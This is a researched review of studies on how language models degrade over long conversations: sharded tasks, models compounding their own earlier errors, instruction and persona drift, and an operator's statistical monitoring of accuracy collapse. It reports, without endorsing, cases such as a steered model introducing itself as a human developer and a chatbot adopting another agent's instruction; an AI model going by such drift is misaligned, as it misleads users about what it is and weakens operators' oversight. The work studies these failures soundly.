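Aptitude, the score in the best runs, fell by 15%, from an average of 76 points to 65. The worst runs fell further, from an average of 53 points to 15. Unreliability, the gap between the best and worst runs, therefore rose by 112%, from 24 points to 50, and lowering the temperature did little to help. The drop in the best runs is also larger than the paper's term "minor" suggests.

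When the whole task came in one message, stronger models were also more reliable. The gap between best and worst runs was 14 points for GPT-4.1 and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the sharded condition, this advantage almost disappeared, with gaps of 47 and 56 points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, about the same share as the other models.

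### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked for behaviour associated with low scores, and the first cause they propose is that models answer too early. Python and maths conversations scored 31 on average when the model's first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. An early answer requires guesses about the missing details, and these may conflict with what the user says later.

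Part of this difference may come from the way the test works. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every conversation in which the model's first answer was correct belongs to the last fifth. That would raise the last group's score, but it cannot explain why the scores of the other four groups also rise, from 31 to 41, 52 and 60.

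The second cause is that models rely too heavily on their earlier answers. Their answers became longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same tasks given in a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer (850 characters versus 668). The researchers believe that the models kept adding to old answers without removing the wrong assumptions in them. Length is only indirect evidence of this, and experiments that delete or replace the earlier replies are a better test.

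Models also neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third. If the models had cited documents from every turn equally, each turn would have received 12.5%. The imbalance was smaller in stronger models.

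The last proposed cause is the length of the replies. For each model and example, the researchers compared the two runs with the shortest replies with the two runs with the longest. The runs with the shortest replies scored 41 on average and those with the longest scored 36. The difference was greatest for Python (55 against 43) and database queries (44 against 31). Difficult examples cannot account for the result, because each comparison uses the same model and example. However, a model that is already confused may write more, in which case the long replies would be a result of the confusion rather than its cause. The pattern was also reversed for tool calls, where the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest.

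### Would the same thing happen with real users?

The user in these conversations is simulated. It adds a new fact at every turn, never changes its requirements and rarely corrects the model, and by the end it has supplied everything the task requires. Laban and colleagues argue that their figures are probably too low because real conversations are messier. This is plausible for users who contradict themselves or leave something out. But a real user can also help the model in ways the simulated one seldom does, for example by pointing out a wrong assumption as soon as it appears, so the figures could be too low or too high.

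People also rarely give exactly one fact per message. To see whether this mattered, the researchers took 31 tasks that each had eight pieces and grouped the pieces into between one and eight messages. Splitting a task into two messages was enough to make the models much less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 32, 45 and 56.

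The paper concludes that the number of pieces makes little difference and that only giving everything at once helps. That fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, which got no worse after the third message, better than those for GPT-4o, whose score on its worst runs fell from 81 to 38 with two messages and to 19 with eight. The tasks were also more complex than those in the main experiment, most of which had three to five pieces. The result shows that the drop doesn't depend on giving one fact per turn, but it is weak support for the paper's claim that the drop will occur in any conversation with missing details and two or more turns.

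In at least one case, splitting a task did no harm. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents into English about as well when they received two more sentences at each turn as when they had the whole document. A translator can leave the earlier translations unchanged when new sentences arrive, but when a user adds a condition to a database query, the model may have to rewrite the whole query.

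The scoring rule favours the sharded condition. A model given a task in five pieces can answer up to five times, and its best answer counts, whereas a model given the whole task in one message can answer only once. If only the last answer counted, the sharded scores would be the same or lower.

The problem persisted in newer models. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks on models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The drop was 33%, compared with 39% for the original models, and on Python some models lost only 10% to 20%. The Decoder says the comparison was between the sharded and concatenated conditions. If the team calculated the 33% that way, the matching figure for the older models is about 36%, and the improvement is about three percentage points rather than six. The rerun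 came before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so it does not show how the latest models perform.

### How much of the loss comes from rewording

Rewording had only a small effect in the original experiment, but it can have a large one when a system searches for documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) applied the same three conditions to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents before each reply and adds the best matches to the model's context. The study covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, with seven search methods and about 1.5 million simulated conversations.

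Each of the 750 questions requires several facts. A clue may describe a person instead of naming them, as in "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. It fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the program searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points, or 16.3%, when it searched with only the latest message. With all the messages, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

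The concatenated condition divides the total loss into two parts:

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{sharded}} = (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{concat}}) + (P_{\text{concat}} - P_{\text{sharded}})$$

The first part is the drop in score from rewording the question, and the second is the change from spreading it over several turns. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, while giving the systems the pieces one at a time raised scores by 0.6 points compared with giving them the same pieces together.

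Extra turns can raise the score because the program searches again at every turn and may find a document it missed before. With a simple keyword search, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points and the extra turns raised it by 5.2. With HippoRAG, a method that first has a language model pick out the names in the question, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points, but the extra turns lowered it by another 3.4.

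Without search, the models lost 2.5 points when the questions were reworded and another 1.5 when they were split across turns. The second loss is about 7% of the concatenated score, far less than the 36% in the original experiment. The answers here are short facts, whereas most of the original tasks required the model to build something and revise it. Laban and colleagues expected the largest losses on such tasks.

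Handa and Azad also argue that models fail to combine evidence from different turns. Even when models had found every document they needed in both the full and the sharded conversations, they scored 11.6 points lower in the sharded ones. But the sharded conversations also changed the original wording, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the turns from that of rewording.

The loss varied between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Cost limited how many commercial models the researchers could include. Counting shared words can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently, but the decline remained when a language model judged answers from three of the models by meaning.

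### When the later questions may be harder

Two other tests from 2026 ask the model a series of questions without also giving it the same task in a single message. Scores fall after the first question, but the later questions may be harder.

*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses real patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians give advice. Five models each answered every patient's questions in order, with their own earlier replies kept in the context. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the physician's. The table shows the average scores for 238 conversations.

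| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, with the physician's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

After a wrong reply, the next one was wrong 35% to 44% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% after a correct one. One error may have led to another, but a difficult medical case would also produce several wrong replies in a row.

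If the models' own errors had caused most of the decline, the physicians' replies should have restored the scores. They helped Claude Haiku a little, made no clear difference to Gemini, and made the other three models worse. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the scores declined mainly because follow-up questions are harder. However, the replacement also shortened the earlier replies. Physicians wrote 62 words on average and GPT-5 wrote 386, so the model had much less text to draw on.

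The physicians' replies are also an imperfect standard. Munnangi and Savage note that forum answers vary in completeness and that physicians should check a sample of GPT-4o's marks. In the main condition, the patients were responding to a physician, so they may refer to advice that the model never gave.

In November 2026, *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan) tested nine models that could use software tools. Each conversation starts with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" will take place. In this example, the simulated user means a Lakers basketball game in October but says so only if the model asks. After the model answers, the user makes two further requests that build on the conversation.

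The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 69.6% of the requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of the conversations. If each request had an independent 69.6% chance of success, the model would complete all three 34% of the time ($0.696^3$). The actual figure is higher, so successes tend to occur in the same conversations, perhaps because some problems are easier than others. The gap between 69.6% and 39.8% therefore does not mean that errors build up.

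All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request, then 65.4% and 68.6% on the follow-ups. From the first request to the last, scores fell by between 2 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 16 points (GPT-OSS 120B), but GPT-5.4-mini also had the lowest score on the first request.

The marking may account for some of this. A language model judged the answer to each request using only the tool results from that request, so it could fail an answer that correctly reused an earlier result. Gholami and colleagues did not measure how much this lowered the scores for follow-ups. The simulated user also based its follow-ups on what each model had said, so the nine models did not all face the same questions.

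## Experiments that alter or remove the model's earlier replies

A model that receives a task in pieces can later treat one of its own guesses as a fact. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants the total cost of John's physical therapy. John went twice a week for six weeks, and each session lasted two hours. Before the user gives a price, the model writes about what John would pay if his insurance covered 80% of the cost. The user then says that an hour costs $125, so the right answer is 24 × $125 = $3,000. The model answers $600, which is 20% of that, although the user never mentioned insurance.

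We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the earlier reply caused the error, because the model might have invented the insurance in its last reply anyway. To find out, researchers keep the user's messages as they were, change or remove only the model's earlier replies, and have it answer again. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) uses the simplest version, which removes all of the model's earlier replies. If the model gives more correct answers without them, they had reduced its accuracy overall.

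Removing the replies also shortens the context, and models tend to do worse with long contexts whatever they contain. To control for length, researchers can replace the replies with neutral filler of the same length, or compare histories that look alike but contain different numbers of errors.

### Planting wrong answers

Sinha and colleagues took the second approach. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

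The researchers then wrote the earlier replies themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the first turn, which is an effect of the conversation's length. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. This second effect is called self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often because its own earlier errors are in the context.

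Each answer is scored against the running total in the history, even if that total is wrong. If the total in the history is 50 but the true total is 40, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as correct. The drop in accuracy therefore came from new mistakes, not from carrying a wrong total forward.

Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but they were no better at withstanding earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but all three got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because of models' ability to learn from examples in their context. A long run of wrong totals acts as a set of examples of wrong addition, and larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

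A single planted error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger and start each reply with the number of records so far. Without a planted error, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 replies. Serval then changed the count in one past reply to ten too many. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 replies later. All of those later replies would be correct under the scoring for the running sum, since each adds one to the previous count.

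When every later message opened with the right count, all 20 runs were correct again within two replies. A single reminder was less reliable. Serval tested it in a harder version of the task, with irrelevant text before each message, where the model lost count without any planted error. Of 15 runs that received one reminder after their first error, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. Of the other two, one recovered very briefly and one ended too soon to tell. A user who corrects a figure once may therefore see the old one come back.

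### Correct answers against the model's own

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) used questions that depend on a date the user gives only once. For example, the user asks who was the UK's prime minister in 2012, and then who was the deputy prime minister "at that time". The model saw either a correct history, a history it had written itself, or only the current question. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered the last question correctly.

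| Questions in the conversation | With correct earlier answers | With its own earlier answers | Current question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 35% | 17% |
| 3 | 54% | 32% | 16% |
| 4 | 55% | 28% | 16% |
| 5 | 53% | 12% | 15% |

The gap between the first two conditions grew from 17 percentage points to 41. With five questions, GPT-4 did slightly worse with its own answers than with no history, even though the history contained the date.

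The gap reflects both the harm done by errors and the information that correct answers supply. For example, some conversations end with a question about how many different people held a post over several years, and a correct history already contains their names. Longer conversations also use different kinds of question, so the rows are less comparable with each other than the columns are.

GPT-4 still got almost half the final questions wrong after a correct history. Atri and colleagues emphasise drift towards the present, in which a model gives today's answer to a question about the past. Where this error was possible, GPT-4 made it on 16% of questions with a correct history and 22% with its own. Many of its other errors may have occurred because it didn't know the facts. All nine models scored higher with correct histories than with their own. However, for several open-weight models the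 published averages don't match the breakdown by length, so their exact figures are doubtful.

### Taking the replies out

Şenol removed the model's earlier replies completely. The first of two studies used 48 maths problems from the sharded-task experiment, each split into four to nine pieces. At the last turn, the model's context contained all the pieces, either with or without its earlier replies. Şenol scored only this last answer.

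| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without its replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (0.688) | 43 of 48 (0.896) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (0.854) | 46 of 48 (0.958) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (0.063) | 17 of 48 (0.354) |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Across the three models, 34 attempts succeeded only without the replies, and five succeeded only with them.

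Wrong answers in the history cannot explain all of this. Every reply had to end with either an answer or a statement that the model needed more information. When its own replies were in the context, Mistral-7B tended to produce another request for information at the last turn, even though it already had everything it needed. It seems to have continued a pattern of requests, much as Serval's model continued its count. Şenol also did not control for length and describes the result as the net effect of keeping the replies.

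Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, included that control. They used all six of the sharded tasks and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. After each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. The short version raised scores by 6.9 points and the long version by 6.8, so the gain came from the content of the replies and hardly at all from their length. (They matched the number of words, not tokens, so the control is approximate.)

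Across all 2,973 conversations, the gain was only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. The same models had lost an average of 18.6 points when the task came in pieces instead of in one message, so replacing the replies recovered about a seventh of that loss.

That average combines large effects in opposite directions. DeepSeek lost 14.9 points when its earlier replies were removed, while the other four models gained about 7 points on average, or roughly 40% of what they had lost. Scores rose by 22.3 points for tool calls and fell by 13.3 for Python code. An earlier reply about code usually contains a draft of the program, and without it the model has to start again. In tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

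Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the score had dropped. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure is inflated because each conversation had about six replacements, and any of them could have improved the result by chance. Of the individual replacements, 32% helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. When the researchers reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, only 43 changed the score in the same direction all three times. In a check on Qwen3-14B, replacing one reply raised the score by 8.5 points compared with rerunning the rest of the conversation without a replacement. How recent a reply was did not predict whether removing it would help.

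### Why another study blames earlier replies for most errors

Chen and colleagues report a much higher figure. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4o classify the cause as a plainly wrong earlier reply, an acceptable but misleading earlier reply, or a new mistake in the last turn. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. The share was also above 70% for the newer models o3 and GPT-5-mini.

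This method doesn't alter the conversation, so it can't show that the model would have succeeded without the earlier reply. When a task arrives in pieces, most early replies contain some guess that a judge could blame. Chen and colleagues also kept only problems that the model usually solved from a single message, which excludes many fresh mistakes on hard problems.

The replacement experiment, by contrast, probably understates the harm from earlier replies. It discards good drafts along with bad guesses, and losing the good drafts offsets part of the benefit, so the average gain is small. The true share of failures due to earlier replies varies with the task and probably lies between the two estimates.

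Chen and colleagues also found a reason why simply deleting earlier replies is too indiscriminate. The last reply usually followed the reasoning of the one before it, about as closely in conversations that ended well as in those that ended badly. They call this tendency contextual inertia, and it is harmless when the earlier reasoning is sound. As in the original sharded-task experiment, performance fell much less in the best runs than on average. The success rate on a single attempt fell by more than 20%, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by less than 7%.

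### A wrong total in a consistent conversation

In a second study, Şenol used 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory liquids and project schedules. Each message reports some events and asks a question with an exact answer. In one example, the user reports that warehouse B has received 40 crates of part X, and in the next turn asks how many crates it holds. Suppose it held 25 before, and the model answered 55 instead of 65. If the user asks again, the model may repeat 55, and then say 45 after ten crates leave. Because these replies are consistent with each other, only someone who keeps a separate count would notice the error.

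The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B was about 0.6 in the first five turns. It fell to between 0.25 and 0.31 in turns 6 to 20, and to about 0.1 after that. Accuracy fell just as far in conversations whose questions stayed easy, so harder questions were not the cause.

Şenol then checked whether an operator without the right answers could have seen this happening. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

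| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Lack of contradiction between neighbouring steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of the reasoning in repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

As the answers became wrong, the reasoning behind them became more similar. Agreement between repeated answers fell only after most of the accuracy was lost.

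Even an operator with an answer key would find it hard to detect a moderate decline in one conversation. Suppose that a monitor averages the last *W* answers from *m* conversations, gives a false alarm 5% of the time and should catch a real drop 80% of the time. The smallest drop it can reliably detect is

$$\delta \geq \frac{1.645\,\sigma_0 + 0.842\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80% and *W* is 20, this comes to 24 percentage points for one conversation and 10 for six. The collapse in Şenol's conversations was larger than that, but it began at the first turn, so the monitor had no normal period to compare it with.

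In a control condition, a program replaced the whole history with a short, correct summary of the current state. Accuracy after turn 20 was then 0.65 to 0.71, and 0.82 to 0.86 when the questions stayed easy. This does not show that the models' replies caused the collapse, because the summary also shortens the context and tracks the state for the model, and Şenol did not test a version with only the user's messages. The models tested are also fairly weak. Şenol could not make the questions hard enough to include Gemma 4 31B, so the study doesn't show whether stronger models would fail in the same way.

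### Why reasoning helps in one test and not in another

When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. But in the sharded tasks, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much of their score as other models.

Both results can be right because the two experiments make different comparisons. Sinha and colleagues compared conversations of the same length with different numbers of errors, while Laban and colleagues compared a conversation with a single message. The loss that Laban and colleagues found can have causes other than the model's own errors, and the small average gain from replacing replies suggests that it does.

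This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning models sometimes stick to their old answers too. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) examines this with questions about videos, in which a new clue can rule out the model's previous answer. In its tests, 14 open-weight models repeated the ruled-out answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four commercial models, including o3, did so 15% to 29% of the time. When a clue ruled out its answer, o3 switched only 52% of the time to one that fitted all the clues.

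Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from the model family that Sinha and colleagues used. They gave Qwen3-4B sharded tasks with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, its score rose from 67% to 79% in maths and from 29% to 63% in code, though it could also write eight times as much. They then trained the model to rely less on its earlier replies, and its scores with reasoning on rose to 92% in maths and 79% in code. The same training changed maths scores on single messages by about 3% at most. Reasoning therefore reduced the problem in these tasks but did not remove it.

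Sinha and colleagues propose two reasons why reasoning worked so well on the running sum. One is that reasoning models are rewarded for correct results in training, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. But o3 and DeepSeek R1 were also trained this way, so this training doesn't protect a model in every task. The other is that the system deleted the reasoning after each turn, so the model started fresh each time. The researchers read the reasoning and found no references to earlier totals, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

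Writing out their steps did not stop ordinary models from making more errors after a history with errors. Gemma3 12B, also an ordinary model, did better when it could see only the most recent turns. This restriction also shortened its context, and it works only for tasks where the latest total is all the model needs.

The kind of early reply may matter more, though none of these experiments tests this directly. In the running sum, the user's messages contain everything needed to work out each total, so a reasoning model can ignore its earlier totals. In a sharded task, the model often answers before it has all the facts, and reasoning can't supply facts that the user hasn't given. The early reply is also a complete solution, and the reasoning models in Yang and colleagues' experiment recovered poorly from errors of that kind.

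Recovery also varies with the type of problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step work helps, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

One direct test would be to remove the early attempts of o3 or DeepSeek R1 from the conversation and see whether their scores returned to the single-message level. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 and found that replacing the earlier replies helped both models, but they limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

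If deleting the reasoning protected the Qwen3 models, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep it, may be more influenced by their earlier mistakes. *FoE* (2026) found that models often reuse errors within a long piece of reasoning, and that some apparent corrections change the wording but keep the wrong value. But keeping the reasoning made models far more consistent in the Hangman test, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

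### How models finish long tasks despite errors

Current models complete very long tasks, which should be nearly impossible if errors lead to more errors. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

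Suppose such a task has one critical step per minute, or 1,620 in all. If any error were fatal, a model would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to succeed half the time, according to the constant-error formula. That is possible on very simple steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a sum in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 0.01% per number after any corrections in its reasoning. Steps in real software work are harder, so the models probably make mistakes and repair them. The time horizon doesn't measure how often this happens, because the test scores only the finished work.

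Software tasks also make recovery easier, because the model can run its program and read the error message, which is evidence from outside its own earlier text. The running sum offers no such evidence, and neither does a conversation with a user who doesn't know the right answer. Performance is weaker where nothing can check the work automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Those tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the lack of feedback may not be the only reason.

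*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier work on self-conditioning edited histories that weren't connected to an environment, such as a set of real files. If a model has saved a faulty file, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the file faulty and removes the model's only reminder of the error.

A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of models acting as agents, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. For example, one model kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

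People who need a dependable result can expect a much shorter horizon. Under the constant-error formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 9 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. These estimates are rough because the formula fits real models poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no figure for 99% because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

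## Experiments on instructions and character over long conversations

A model can stop following an instruction without first making a factual error. In the dinner chat, the replies grew past the 100-word limit although the conversation contained nothing false. Researchers study this by giving a model an instruction or a role, continuing the conversation, and checking at intervals whether the model still keeps to it.

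### Two chatbots with different instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy played the user and was told, for example, to respond with lots of joy. The copy being tested had an instruction such as "Always reply in French". After eight turns, the researchers went back to each turn, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test questions never entered the original conversation, so they could not influence later turns.

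The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations between two chatbots with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight turns, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama 2 also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only pick up from the other's messages.

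Both models are long out of date. Some test questions also made failure more likely, such as one that asked the joyful chatbot to describe its most disappointing experience.

### How attention to the prompt could fade

Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. A model contains many attention heads. For each new token, a head scores every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token *i* at step *t*, the system prompt's share is

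$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

An attention head that weighted all tokens equally would give a prompt of *P* tokens a share of *P*/(*P* + *n*) after *n* more tokens. A 100-token prompt would receive half the weight after 100 tokens of conversation and 5% after 1,900. The prompt would stay in the context but contribute less to each new token as the conversation grew.

The researchers measured this share in one attention head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. Unlike under equal weighting, the share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's own tokens stay close to what is already in the context, while the user's messages bring in new material. They note that the measurement shows only that attention and obedience fall together. When they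 forced more attention onto the prompt, the chatbot followed it better but did worse on a test of general knowledge.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model received two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. Xiang then compared its activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Because the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. After *t* tokens, it had shrunk roughly in proportion to

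$$t^{-\alpha}$$

where α is now a rate of decay, between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. At 0.6, each doubling of the text removes about a third of the difference, and only 8% of the difference at 16 tokens is left at 1,024.

Xiang then raised the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset the dilution that equal weighting would cause. In a model with 160 million parameters, this lowered α near the final layer from 0.65 to 0.25, while the same boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. This result supports the idea that diluted attention weakens the prompt, but also casts doubt on using attention shares to measure the effect. In trained models, a few tokens attract a lot of attention while carrying almost no information about the prompt.

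The evidence is weaker for an actual instruction in a conversation. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer only in French, while a user asked in English for successive chapters of a story. The share of French fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in later turns. A boost that grew with the length of the conversation raised the proportion of conversations entirely in French from 78% to 91%, but a constant boost raised it to 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance. If growing dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have done clearly better than the constant one.

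An instruction can also persist through the model's own text after its direct influence has faded. Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to tell from the text which of two prompts they had received. After 512 tokens, it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but not its details, wording or genre. When a model has been writing in French, the French in its context makes more French likely. If it slipped into English, that text would make more English likely, which would work against the instruction.

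### Finding the assistant character inside a model

A chat model also has a default character, which comes from training and needs no system prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Another model discarded the answers that did not fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, did the same for the model answering as itself, and subtracted:

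$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The Assistant Axis is a direction *v* in a model's activation space. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *v*. Consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant end, while ghost and bard roles are near the other.

Moving the model's activations along the axis also changes what it writes. When the researchers told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

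The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 as the user. All three tested models stayed in their normal range when they helped with coding or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far towards the other end.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on what the user has just said, so this movement may not be drift that builds up gradually. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. The analysis covered all four domains, so the first figure may partly reflect the difference between coding questions and emotional ones. The change also depends on the user's previous message, which would lower the second figure. But if the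 conclusion is right, a model could return to its usual character as soon as the user went back to asking about code.

### Roles that fade towards the default

Models assigned a role often drift back towards their usual character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models for 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and cold personas became warmer in all three. These changes brought each model closer to how it behaved without an assigned style.

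Newer models also drift out of assigned roles. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation lasted 14 turns. Four models rated short stretches of the conversations on an 18-item clinical questionnaire, without seeing the role description. The symptoms faded as the conversation went on, and reminders slowed this but did not stop it. The study left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in those roles, as one would expect if models drift toward their default character. Some of the decline could be natural, since a student who has already described the worst of the day may have fewer symptoms left to mention.

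### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models drift from their default character during real work. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At several points in a session, the researchers made a copy, asked the model in it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. After filler, a model would typically say that it had no preferences, while after a real session it might choose Python and explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well the answer kept to the cautious assistant style. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

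In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations continued the same 1,242-turn session, and 17 of them drifted by at least 0.3 points. Models from the same company could differ greatly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points, while its Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 barely moved, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Reasoning models did not drift consistently more or less than others. Claude had written the session that all 23 models read, so models from other companies may partly have picked up Claude's style.

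Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Most of these tests showed the model only a fixed amount of recent text, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the pattern was the same when the model saw the full text. Replacing the early part of a session with a summary made almost no difference. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the style about as much as the real history, so the cause seems to be real working text in general.

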